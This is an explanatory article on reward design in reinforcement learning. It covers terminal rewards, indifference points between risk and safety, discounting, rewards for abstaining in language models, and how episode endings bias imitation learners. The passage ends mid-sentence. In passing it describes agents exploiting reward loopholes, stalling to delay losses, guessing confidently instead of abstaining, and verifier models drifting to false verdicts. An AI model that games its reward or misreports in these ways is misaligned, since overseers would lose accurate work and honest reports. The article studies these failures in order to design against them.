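# Specifying rewards for success and failure in learned agents, and when a goal of several stages counts as achieved

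## Episodes, returns and rewards paid at the end

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. The environment may be a board game, a simulated house, a factory floor or a computer on which the agent writes and runs code. A human designer decides which events earn a reward and how large it is. For many tasks, the simplest arrangement is to give a single reward at the end of the attempt, with one amount for success and another for failure.

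Little of the literature covers how to choose a reward function. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement-learning agents, gives his impression in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a 300-page reinforcement-learning textbook will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet the reward function, which takes up a few lines of code, largely determines what the agent ends up doing.

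### The basic terms

A state describes the situation at one moment. In chess, it is roughly the position of the pieces and whose turn it is. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network whose weights change during training. Researchers model this setup as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that still matters, such as whether the agent already holds a key.

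An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to the point where rewards stop counting. It may end because the agent has entered a terminal state, such as checkmate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself and yields zero reward from then on. An episode may also end because a time limit runs out before the task is finished, which is called truncation.

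The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and it is the quantity that training tries to raise. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose that the only reward is a 1 at the end. By the survey's calculation, with γ = 0.99 that reward is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17, so the agent gains a little by taking the shorter route. With γ = 1, it would gain nothing by doing so. A low discount factor makes the agent short-sighted. At γ = 0.5, the same reward is worth about 0.00003 from 15 steps away, and almost any small reward nearby outweighs it. Distant penalties are discounted in the same way. The survey also describes a second interpretation of the discount factor, as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step.

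A reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step and informative only at rare events. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the extreme case, a goal-directed task in which the agent receives a nonzero reward only when it reaches the goal, which ends the episode. The size of the reward doesn't affect its sparseness, so a reward of a million at the exit of a maze is as sparse as a reward of 1, because the agent learns nothing from either until it gets out.

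### Wins and losses in board games

Board games are a simple example. The agent gets +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. In chess, capturing the opponent's queen deliberately earns no reward, because an agent rewarded for captures might learn to take many pieces and still lose the game.

Byrnes uses the same setting in a thought experiment to show how much the two reward values matter. In it, AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, is trained on the game of Reversi with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and gets better and better at winning. If the signs are swapped and nothing else changes, the same training produces an agent that gets better and better at losing. If the first agent was superhuman at Reversi, the second will be superhuman at what he calls "Anti-Reversi". This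 conclusion is safe because only the reward value defines victory in the training procedure. It is harder to determine what a trained agent comes to pursue, as distinct from what earned it reward.

In principle, an agent can learn all the moves of a game from a reward given only at the end, with one number for a win and another for a loss. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, used Go to explain the idea to Communications of the ACM. No one has to tell the player whether a move was good, because "it led to a win, so it was a good move." The difficulty, according to the article, is that a game has many moves and only one result, and it is notoriously hard to work out which moves deserve the credit. There are two main ways to do this.

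### Passing value backwards

One way is to keep a value estimate for every state, a number that stands for the return the agent can expect from there on. The procedure repeatedly replaces each state's estimate with the best figure available one step ahead:

new V(s) = the largest, over all actions, of [reward for the action + γ × old V(next state)]

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how value spreads back from a reward given only at the end. Its example is a four-by-four grid with walls, where the exit is eight moves from the start and only reaching the exit earns a reward. All estimates begin at zero. If the reward is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the first sweep over the grid raises the value of any square next to the exit to 1 and changes nothing else, because only from there can an action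 earn the reward. The second sweep gives 0.9 to squares two moves away, and the third gives 0.81 to squares three moves away. The exit itself stays at zero, since nothing follows it. The starting square gets a value above zero, about 0.48, only in the eighth sweep, and until then no direction from the start looks better than another. From that point on, an agent that always steps towards the highest estimate reaches the exit by the shortest path.

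Each sweep moves the terminal reward back one step, so the number of sweeps needed to reach a square equals its distance from the exit. This calculation assumes a complete map of the grid, which a learning agent doesn't have. The agent can update only the states it visits, and its estimates all stay at zero until an episode reaches the exit. In the simplest form of learning from experience, that first success changes only the estimate for the last square before the exit. A later episode that passes through that square then updates the estimate for the square visited just before it.

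Zhai and colleagues showed this effect in a small experiment on the arcade game Pacman, in which the player must eat all the food pellets on a board while a ghost gives chase. The agent learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps a value estimate for each action in each state. With a reward of 10 for winning, −10 for getting caught and nothing in between, it won 0.6% of games after 1,000 training episodes and 89.5% after 1,500. With an added reward of 1 for each pellet, it already won 78% after 1,000 episodes. By 2,500 episodes, the agent rewarded only at the end won 96.0% of games, and the agent also rewarded for pellets won 98.4%. Rewarding only the outcome made early learning much slower, but the agent nearly caught up. However, the game is small and easy to learn from, since even a lost episode taught the agent something about the ghost.

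### Making the moves of a winning episode more likely

Policy-gradient methods take the other approach and change the policy directly, without a map of values. The agent plays a batch of episodes. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that every action in a winning episode becomes slightly more probable in the state where the agent took it, and every action in a losing episode becomes slightly less probable.

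Suppose an agent plays ten games of forty moves each and wins three. Training then encourages the 120 moves from the games it won and discourages the 280 from the games it lost, even though some of the 120 were blunders that the opponent failed to punish and many of the 280 were good. The method still works because these errors average out over many games. Suppose a certain move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average reward after that move is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, compared with zero without it. But a single game yields either +1 or −1, so the average over n games is uncertain by about 1/√n. For one move in one kind of position, it therefore takes about 400 games, which bring the uncertainty down to 0.05, to distinguish a gain of 0.10 from noise.

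Developers train language models on mathematics problems in a similar way, treating a written solution as the episode and a correct final answer as the win. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy criticized this method in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. The model makes perhaps a hundred attempts, and a few reach the right answer. Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in those few more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before it recovered. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw" because minutes of work produce a single number to learn from. He still thinks the method is better than the imitation of human examples that preceded it, because a model searching for a correct answer can find solutions that no human showed it. His complaint is that the method is wasteful, though with enough attempts the wrong turns should average out, as blunders do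 in chess.

Many systems combine the two approaches by using a value estimate as a baseline. They encourage an action only to the extent that the result exceeds the estimate, which reduces noise. However, neither approach can start learning until some episodes turn out better than others.

### A key, a door and an exit

In a small example task, a wall divides a grid of squares into two rooms. The agent and a key are in one room, and the exit is in the other. The wall has one door, which is locked. The goal has three stages, which are fetching the key, opening the door with it and reaching the exit. The episode ends when the agent reaches the exit or the time limit. In the simplest version, the agent receives 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else.

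Researchers use a published version of this task, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, as a standard test. It is part of a collection of grid environments, and its grids range from 5×5 to 16×16 squares. The agent can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object and operate the door, but it sees only a 7×7 patch of squares. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for success and 0 for failure, so an agent that succeeds in half the permitted steps gets 0.55 and one that succeeds on the last step gets 0.1. The foundation describes the environment as difficult for classical algorithms "because of the sparse reward".

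An untrained agent acts more or less at random. If, within the time limit, it reaches the key in 5% of episodes, opens the door in 5% of those, and reaches the exit in 5% of those, then it completes all three stages with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or once in 8,000 episodes. If an episode lasts 100 steps, the agent takes an average of 800,000 actions for each reward it receives. The chance of no success in 8,000 episodes is about 37%, and even in 24,000 it is about 5%. A fourth stage of the same difficulty would lower the success rate to one in 160,000 episodes.

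If an agent has a 5% chance of passing each of three successive stages and is rewarded only for passing all three, nearly 99 in 100 batches of 100 episodes will contain only zero rewards. A policy-gradient method trained on those batches has no successful episode to reinforce. Giving −1 for failure instead of 0 would not help, because every episode in the batch would then get the same −1. The waste is worst for near misses, since the one episode in 400 that gets as far as opening the door receives the same reward as one in which the agent spins in a corner until time runs out. Real stages differ in difficulty, but the probabilities still multiply whenever every stage must succeed before the agent gets any reward.

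In *GRIDTOPIX*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021) took three simulated tasks that agents had learned well with a reward for progress at every step. They removed that reward, so that only the reward at the end depended on the goal. Two agents that had to carry a piece of furniture to a target together went from 58% success to 1%. In a football exercise with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, the score fell from 0.6 to 0.1. An agent navigating through buildings fell from 55 to 0 on a measure that combines success with the directness of the route. The agents often learned nothing useful in millions of steps.

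Those algorithms date from 2021, and the same paper contains evidence that the reward was only part of the problem. Its hypothesis was that the agents were failing because they had to learn to see and plan at once. To test this, agents first learned simplified grid versions of the tasks, still with terminal rewards only, and agents with camera images then learned to imitate them. Navigation rose from 0 to 64, above the 55 of the original agent with its step-by-step reward, and football returned to 0.6. Furniture moving reached only 25%. A terminal reward can evidently be enough to define a task even when the agent fails to learn it for other reasons.

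Jain and colleagues also explain why a designer might accept such a reward. To reward progress, the designer must be able to measure how far the agent is from the goal in any state it might reach, and for some tasks no fast way to compute that distance is known. Checking whether the agent has reached the goal is usually much easier, though they concede that they cannot prove this in general.

### What the designer has to decide

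Rewards given at the end of an episode are easier to specify, but they still require choices, even when the goal is "reach the exit" in a grid with one key and one door. The designer has to decide whether running out of time earns a penalty or zero reward and, if the grid also contains a pit, how a fall should score compared with never trying. The designer also has to decide when the episode ends, and whether an agent that stops at the time limit has failed or has only been interrupted.

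The stated mission in *Door Key* is to use the key, open the door and then get to the goal, but the reward depends only on reaching the goal. This works because the door is locked and the wall has no gap. If a mistake in the layout left a gap, an agent could walk through it and collect the full reward without touching the key. In a task where the environment doesn't enforce the order of the steps, the designer has to specify it explicitly.

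Some program, model or person has to judge whether the rewarded outcome has happened, and the agent's reward depends on that judgment even when it is wrong. Byrnes gives the example that a penalty for lying is in practice the same rule as a penalty for getting caught lying, even though the first seems a good idea and the second a bad one. The penalty can only take effect when somebody catches the lie.

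## Choosing the values of win, loss, draw and inaction

When an episode can end in only two ways and the discount factor is 1, the exact reward values matter little as long as a win earns more than a loss. If an agent wins with probability p, rewards of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss give it an expected return of p, as Knox notes in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Rewards of +1 and −1 give 2p − 1, and rewards of 500 and −3 give 503p − 3. All three increase with p, so the same policy is best under each.

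The values start to matter once a third outcome is possible, such as a draw in chess or a self-driving car staying parked. The agent can then choose between a safe option and a gamble, and the spacing between the three rewards determines how likely success must be for the gamble to be the better choice.

### The indifference point

Suppose the safe option has a certain return, and the gamble succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails. The two are equally good when

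G(safe) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(failure)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(safe) − G(failure)] ÷ [G(success) − G(failure)]

This value of p is the indifference point. An agent that maximises its expected return gambles when its chance of success is above this point and plays safe when it is below.

Knox gives the example of a car that earns 10 for reaching its destination, −50 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. These values rank the outcomes correctly, but the indifference point is 50 ÷ 60, or 5/6, so driving has a higher expected return than staying parked whenever the car completes more than five trips in six. A car that crashes on one trip in ten would still average 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 by driving, though few people would accept that risk as passengers.

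A designer can avoid this by choosing the acceptable risk first and calculating the penalty from it. If the safe option is worth 0, the penalty for failure has to be the reward for success multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the lowest acceptable probability of success. If arriving is worth 10 and the car should stay parked unless it crashes less than once in 1,000 trips, the penalty must be 10 × 999 = 9,990. Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the indifference point, but clipping them can. Some training code clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1 to keep learning stable. With 1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision, this lowers the indifference point from 0.999999 to 1/2.

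The same formula covers draws. The indifference point, the chance of winning at which playing on is worth the same as a draw, is 1/2 with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. With the 3, 1 and 0 points of a football league, it is 1/3. Suppose an agent can force a draw or play on with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. Playing on has an expected reward of −0.2 under the first scheme, which is worse than the 0 for a draw, and 1.2 under the second, which is better than the 1 for a draw. If playing on can also lead to a draw, it is worth the risk under +1/0/−1 when wins are more likely than losses, and under 3/1/0 when wins are more than half as likely as losses.

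The football scheme also encourages both sides to play recklessly when an agent trains against copies of itself. A decisive game gives the two sides 3 points in total, while a draw gives them only 2. Two equally strong players therefore average 1.5 points each if they avoid draws, but only 1 if they always draw. Under +1/0/−1 the total is always zero, so neither side has that incentive.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

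Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this calculation to published research. They collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 closely, in most cases writing to the researchers for details the papers left out. In one of the 10, the car couldn't crash. For the other nine, they estimated the return in three cases: the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, it stays parked, or it arrives safely.

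| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town, reward for distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, reward for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town, reward for matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town, separate planner for manoeuvres | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
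| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(For the crowd task the paper prints a crash return of −515.71, but its formula gives about −2,342, which is also the value that its indifference point requires.)

In seven of the nine tasks, the crash returns more than staying parked. These have no indifference point, since even a car that crashed on every trip would do better by driving. In most of the seven, the crash also earns nearly half the return of a safe arrival, because the car has covered half the distance and the collision penalty is almost nothing by comparison. In the town task with a reward for speed, for example, the car earns its speed in km/h ten times a second, or 600 per second at 60 km/h. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is 100, which is more than a single reward of 60, but the car earns it back in a sixth of a second. The task with a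 separate planner goes wrong differently, by penalizing the parked car for every second it fails to match the desired speed.

The other two reward functions rank the outcomes correctly but favour driving even when crashes are frequent. At the intersection, the indifference point is 9.1 ÷ 10.9 = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car should go ahead even if it crashes once every 0.11 km. In the crowd, the figure is about 1 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions favours going ahead at 2,000 times that estimated rate.

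These estimates are rough because Knox and colleagues ignored discounting and assumed a route of 1 km where a paper didn't give the length. But the gaps in the table are so large that different assumptions would probably not reverse the result. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the racing game shouldn't be judged by real-world safety standards, and excluding it leaves six failures out of eight. The nine papers date from 2017 to 2020, and their cars drove in simulators. The estimates therefore show what those rewards would favour if used on a road, not how current self-driving cars behave.

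A heavy crash penalty can also keep a car from learning to drive. An untrained car crashes on most trips, so it may learn that driving loses reward and settle on never moving. Suppose it crashes on nine trips in ten. With rewards of 10 for success, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying still, driving returns −44 on average. If the penalty is only 1, driving returns 0.1, slightly more than staying still, so the car has reason to keep driving and learning. But the indifference point is then 1/11, so even after the car has learned to drive, it will prefer driving to staying still whenever its chance of success is above 1/11.

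Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They reply that the reward function defines the task, so it should not depend on how well the current policy drives. A penalty low enough to keep an unskilled policy moving becomes too low as the policy improves. They suggest, but did not test, starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value during training. Their indifference test is one of eight checks for reward functions. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers driving, found no comprehensive framework for validating reward functions other than these checks, but objects that people can't realistically carry out some of them by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

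### What discounting does to wins and losses

With discounting, a win is worth less the later it comes, so an agent that is winning should finish quickly. At γ = 0.99, a win is worth 0.904 at step 10 and 0.818 at step 20. A loss shrinks by the same factors, and at step 200 it lowers the return by only 0.134. An agent that is certain to lose therefore raises its return by stalling, for instance by shuffling pieces back and forth in a hopeless chess position.

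Stalling can help a losing agent, since an opponent may blunder if the game goes on long enough. Where stalling only wastes time, the designer can set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so that a loss is worth 0 whenever it happens. This scheme is equivalent to +1 and −1 unless rewards are discounted, in which case only +1 and −1 gives a losing agent a reason to prolong the game.

Discounting also changes how much risk is worth taking. Suppose an agent can attack at once and win 85% of the time at step 10, or play a slower plan that wins 92% of the time at step 30. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the attack is worth 0.85 × 0.904 = 0.77 and the slower plan is worth 0.92 × 0.740 = 0.68, so the agent should attack even though it will lose almost twice as often.

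In driving, the distortion can be much larger because the steps are short. At ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, Knox calculates that a reward keeps 10% of its value after 22.9 seconds and 1% after 45.8 seconds. The penalty of 9,990 meant to limit crashes to one in 1,000 trips is discounted to about 24 when the crash is a minute away, so a small immediate reward can outweigh it.

Knox recommends not discounting rewards in tasks that end. He argues that people don't judge outcomes by exponential discounting and that an undiscounted return is easier to interpret. He distinguishes the discount factor that defines the task from the one the learning algorithm uses to keep training stable. In the deep-learning papers he has seen, the algorithm's factor is at most 0.999 and usually no more than 0.99. An agent may therefore learn to stall even though the task's definition gives it no reason to. Comparing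 the agent's discounted and undiscounted returns would help reveal this.

### Bonuses for speed and margin

Designers who want an agent to finish quickly often charge it for every step. With −1 per step until it reaches the goal, the return is simply the time taken with a minus sign. When the agent can also fail, the step cost shifts the indifference point. The intersection reward in the table consists of 1 for crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. Without the step cost, the indifference point would be 10/11, or 0.909. With it, the car loses 1 by waiting until time runs out, and the indifference point falls to 0.835. A cost of a hundredth per step has nearly doubled the acceptable rate of crashes, from 9% to 17%. (Step costs can also make it worthwhile to end an episode early, which is a matter for the rules on when episodes end.)

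Another method is to reduce the reward for success as time passes. Jain and colleagues write this as

r × (1 − αt/T)

where r is the reward for success, t is the number of steps taken, T is the limit and α is a number between 0 and 1. The *Door Key* reward has this form, with α = 0.9. Since α can't exceed 1, a late success never scores below a failure, which a step cost doesn't guarantee. But a large α still encourages risk. Suppose a fast route succeeds 60% of the time and uses a fifth of the steps, and a safe route succeeds 80% of the time and uses three fifths. With α = 0.9 the fast route is worth 0.49 and the safe one 0.37. The safe route is better only if α is below about 0.56. For their furniture-moving task, Jain and colleagues set α to 0, so the time taken made no difference to the reward for success.

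Rewarding the margin of victory has a similar effect. It gives the agent more to learn from, since a loss by one point scores differently from a loss by fifty. But if the reward is the difference in points, a coin flip between winning by 20 and losing by 10 is worth 5 on average, so the agent should prefer it to a certain win by 1. The same reward can make an agent that is behind too cautious. It should accept a certain loss by 5 over a 20% chance of winning by 1 and an 80% chance of losing by 20.

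If a faster or larger win earns a bonus on top of a fixed reward, keeping the bonus small limits how much of its chance of winning the agent will give up to get it. If a loss is worth 0, an ordinary win 1 and the best possible win 1 + b, the agent should never give up more than a fraction b/(1 + b) of that chance. For example, an agent that could win 90% of the time might accept winning 86% of the time to get the bonus if b = 0.05, or 45% if b = 1.

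### Answering, erring and abstaining

The same choice arises when a language model might answer a question wrongly. Answering is the gamble, and saying "I don't know" is the safe option. Under the usual grading, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. This puts the indifference point at 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this grading encourages models to state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

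Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. The paper prints 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3. Some school examinations have long used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions for each question to state the threshold, so that a model can adjust to it. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often can score best under one penalty and a model that rarely abstains under another.

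They proposed this for tests, and others have used similar rewards in training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared this with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. It trained models with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-valued reward gives both −1, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The three-valued reward puts the abstention above the average, so the model learns to abstain.

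The two rewards produced very different results. In one set of tests, a model with 8 billion parameters answered questions from four benchmarks with the help of retrieved documents. After training with the two-valued reward, it answered 52.2% correctly and 47.7% wrongly, so it almost never abstained. With the three-valued reward, it answered 44.4% correctly and 18.8% wrongly. Wei and colleagues score each model by subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage correct, which favours the three-valued reward because it uses the same weights. But the three-valued reward led to only 7.8 fewer correct answers per hundred questions and 28.9 fewer wrong ones, so it is better under any weights that treat a wrong answer as doing more than about 0.27 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

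*TIAR* (2026) points out that rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer set the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of success, whatever the question. It proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on how often the model succeeds at that question, falling from 1 if every attempt fails, through 0 if half succeed, to −1 if all succeed. These values lie on the line 1 − 2p, where p is the success rate. The expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, so abstaining is still better exactly when p is below one half. The proposal doubles the difference in expected reward between the two options, which may speed up learning.

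Other designs vary the reward for abstaining directly. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abstain partway through its reasoning, which ends the episode and gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the probability of being correct equals the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

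### When training doesn't follow the arithmetic

An indifference point describes what the best policy would do, but training may not find that policy. In several experiments from 2026, agents learned a different one.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with rewards of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering and abstaining have equal expected reward when the probability of being correct is τ. Dividing these values by 1 − τ gives the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. Before training, the model answered 79% of a set of trivia questions when told the threshold τ, and got 43% of those answers wrong. Training made it more cautious, but only one of four versions of the method had an average score above zero, the score for never answering. The differences between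 versions were too inconsistent across repeated runs to show which was best.

Because training subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, raising the threshold τ has an effect only if at least one response in the group abstains. At τ = 0.65, a correct answer receives 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65. At τ = 0.85, they receive 0.15 and −0.85. The difference is 1 in both cases, so if every response is an answer, subtracting the average removes the threshold, and the model gets no signal that errors now carry a larger penalty.

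The common practice of also dividing by the spread of the rewards can remove the effect of the penalty's size, even when some responses abstain. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. In a group of eight responses with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the average is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer's normalised score is −√7, or about −2.65, whatever the value of λ. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. Once answers are this rare, the model trains as if the penalty were 1. A designer who sets λ = 4.5 wants the model to answer only when it is at least 82% confident, but training pushes that threshold towards 50%.

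The same analysis describes a more serious failure, in which the model stops answering, like the car that never moves. If answering every question would lose reward on average, training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, even on questions it would probably get right. As answers become rarer, the updates that could correct this become smaller. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but its effect weakens at the same rate. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. A larger model later recovered, though in a single run. The mathematical results rest on simplifying assumptions that ordinary language models don't meet, so it is unclear how common this collapse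 is.

They solve this by taking the decision to abstain out of training. The model answers every question, states its confidence c, and earns 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This score is highest on average when c equals the true probability of being right. The developer applies the threshold for abstaining after training and can change it without retraining. Terven and colleagues got their best results from a similar approach, in which a separately trained component estimated whether each answer was correct and withheld the doubtful ones. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, this component raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. But on a second dataset, it still scored below a model that never answers.

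An agent's chance of success also changes as it learns, so it can start on the wrong side of the indifference point and later cross it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied models that judge whether a program is correct. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so the verdict "correct" always earns a fixed reward b. The verdict "buggy" earns r if the model supplies an input on which the program fails, and 0 otherwise. When the program is buggy, "correct" is the safe option, and the indifference point is b/r. Most of their experiments used logic puzzles with the same structure.

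In four runs on the puzzles, the model's initial success rate was 95% of the indifference point. All four first drifted towards the safe but false verdict. But the model was getting better at supplying valid evidence, and by the end it gave the honest verdict 68 to 85% of the time. In four comparison runs, the honest verdict received a random reward with the same initial average, so supplying better evidence did not increase the reward. All four collapsed to the false verdict.

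Bottman and Oblomkov also tested something close to the gradual penalty that Knox and colleagues had proposed for cars. They used harder puzzles, where the initial success rate was 92% of the indifference point. Models trained on the final reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15% honest, and were at most 47% honest after 160 steps. Models that first trained on a more generous reward, and switched to the final one only once they had improved, stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. The models had 3 billion parameters and there were only three runs, but the result supports starting with lenient values and tightening them later. However, the values can be too lenient. When the reward for finding bugs was so generous that the initial success rate was three times the indifference point, two models trained on real code ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

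## Deciding when the episode ends

An agent collects no reward after a terminal state. Ending the episode therefore increases its total reward if continuing would have brought a net loss, and reduces it if continuing would have brought a net gain.

Suppose a grid contains an exit and a pit, and reaching either one ends the episode. The agent loses 1 for every step and earns 10 at the exit. Without discounting, walking to an exit 50 steps away returns 10 − 50 = −40, while jumping into a pit two steps away returns −2. The agent does best to jump unless the designer adds a penalty of more than 38 for the fall. This problem is easy to miss in a small test, because if the exit is only ten steps away, walking there returns 0 and the agent avoids the pit even without a penalty for falling.

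A positive reward for every step causes the opposite problem. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step, an episode can last up to 200 steps, and finishing the task earns a further 10. Finishing at step 50 returns 60 and stalling until the limit returns 200, so the reward for finishing would have to exceed 150 for the agent to do better by finishing then.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the tendency to prolong an episode survival bias and the tendency to cut it short termination bias. If every episode had the same length, adding a constant to the reward at each step would raise every policy's return by the same amount and change nothing. When the agent can affect the length, the constant becomes a payment or a charge for staying. (Ending the episode at the first moment of success raises a separate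 problem for robots, since an object that touches its target may not stay there.)

### Imitation learners that loop or quit

In adversarial imitation learning, whether rewards are positive or negative depends on the formula that computes them, so the sign is harder to see than when a designer writes rewards by hand. An expert demonstrates the task, and a network called the discriminator learns to estimate the probability D that a given action in a given state came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D under both of two common formulas, but −log(1 − D) is never negative and log D is never positive.

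*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that a detour can raise the return even when the discriminator correctly gives the wrong move no reward. Its smallest example has a starting state, a middle state and a goal. The expert moves from the start to the middle and then to the goal, which ends the episode. Another policy moves to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. A discriminator that distinguishes the two policies as well as possible gives a reward of 0.301 for moving to the middle, 0.477 for moving to the goal and 0 for moving back, which the expert never does. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expert's path returns 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.773, while the path with the loop returns 0.301 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.301 + 0.970 × 0.477 = 1.059.

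The same bias can make a bad imitator look good. In one experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward and whose episode ends when it falls. The robot therefore earned the same positive reward for every action and had no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because it could earn more only by staying upright. That was better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly. The positive formula failed on tasks where the robot had to finish quickly. A robot arm did not learn to reach a block or push one block against another, even from 600 human demonstrations.

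Formulas that can produce negative rewards have the opposite bias. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tests for this with two tasks. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so the best policy is to keep alternating in the first and end the episode in the second. Of three implementations of the same imitation algorithm, two matched the expert on the first task but did worse than random on the second, while the third succeeded only on the second. With either task alone, at least one biased implementation would have passed, so readers of a published comparison that used only one kind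 of task could mistake the bias for skill.

### Changing what the end is worth

One remedy is to assign a reward to the state after the end. In the grid with the pit, the designer could make an agent that falls keep losing 1 per step until step 200. Falling would then return −200, while walking to the exit would still return −40.

Kostrikov and colleagues had the discriminator learn this reward. They added a marker to the state to show that the episode was over, and the discriminator scored the marked state like any other. If the expert's episodes reach the end and the agent's don't, the discriminator associates the marked state with the expert and gives it a high reward. If only the agent's episodes end, because the expert never falls, the marked state gets a low reward. With this change, the robot arm learned to imitate the demonstrations.

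The method marks every kind of ending with the same state, which is a problem when an episode can end in failure as well as success. Jena and colleagues tested it in a small grid where the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one. Opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red door is open. The expert's episodes all end, so the discriminator may reward any ending, including when an agent goes straight to the blue door. In this grid and two others with more than one way to end, the method converged to suboptimal policies. A designer who can distinguish the kinds of ending can avoid this by giving each its own terminal reward.

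Jena and colleagues proposed a formula that can be positive or negative, log D − log(1 − D), which they call neutral. It penalises the backward half of a loop as much as it rewards the forward half, so looping gains nothing. It did better than the alternatives in their grids, over three runs of each. Their argument assumes a perfect discriminator, however, and the formula fares much worse on simulated robots. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared formulas on six tasks, with scores normalised so that good imitation is near 1:

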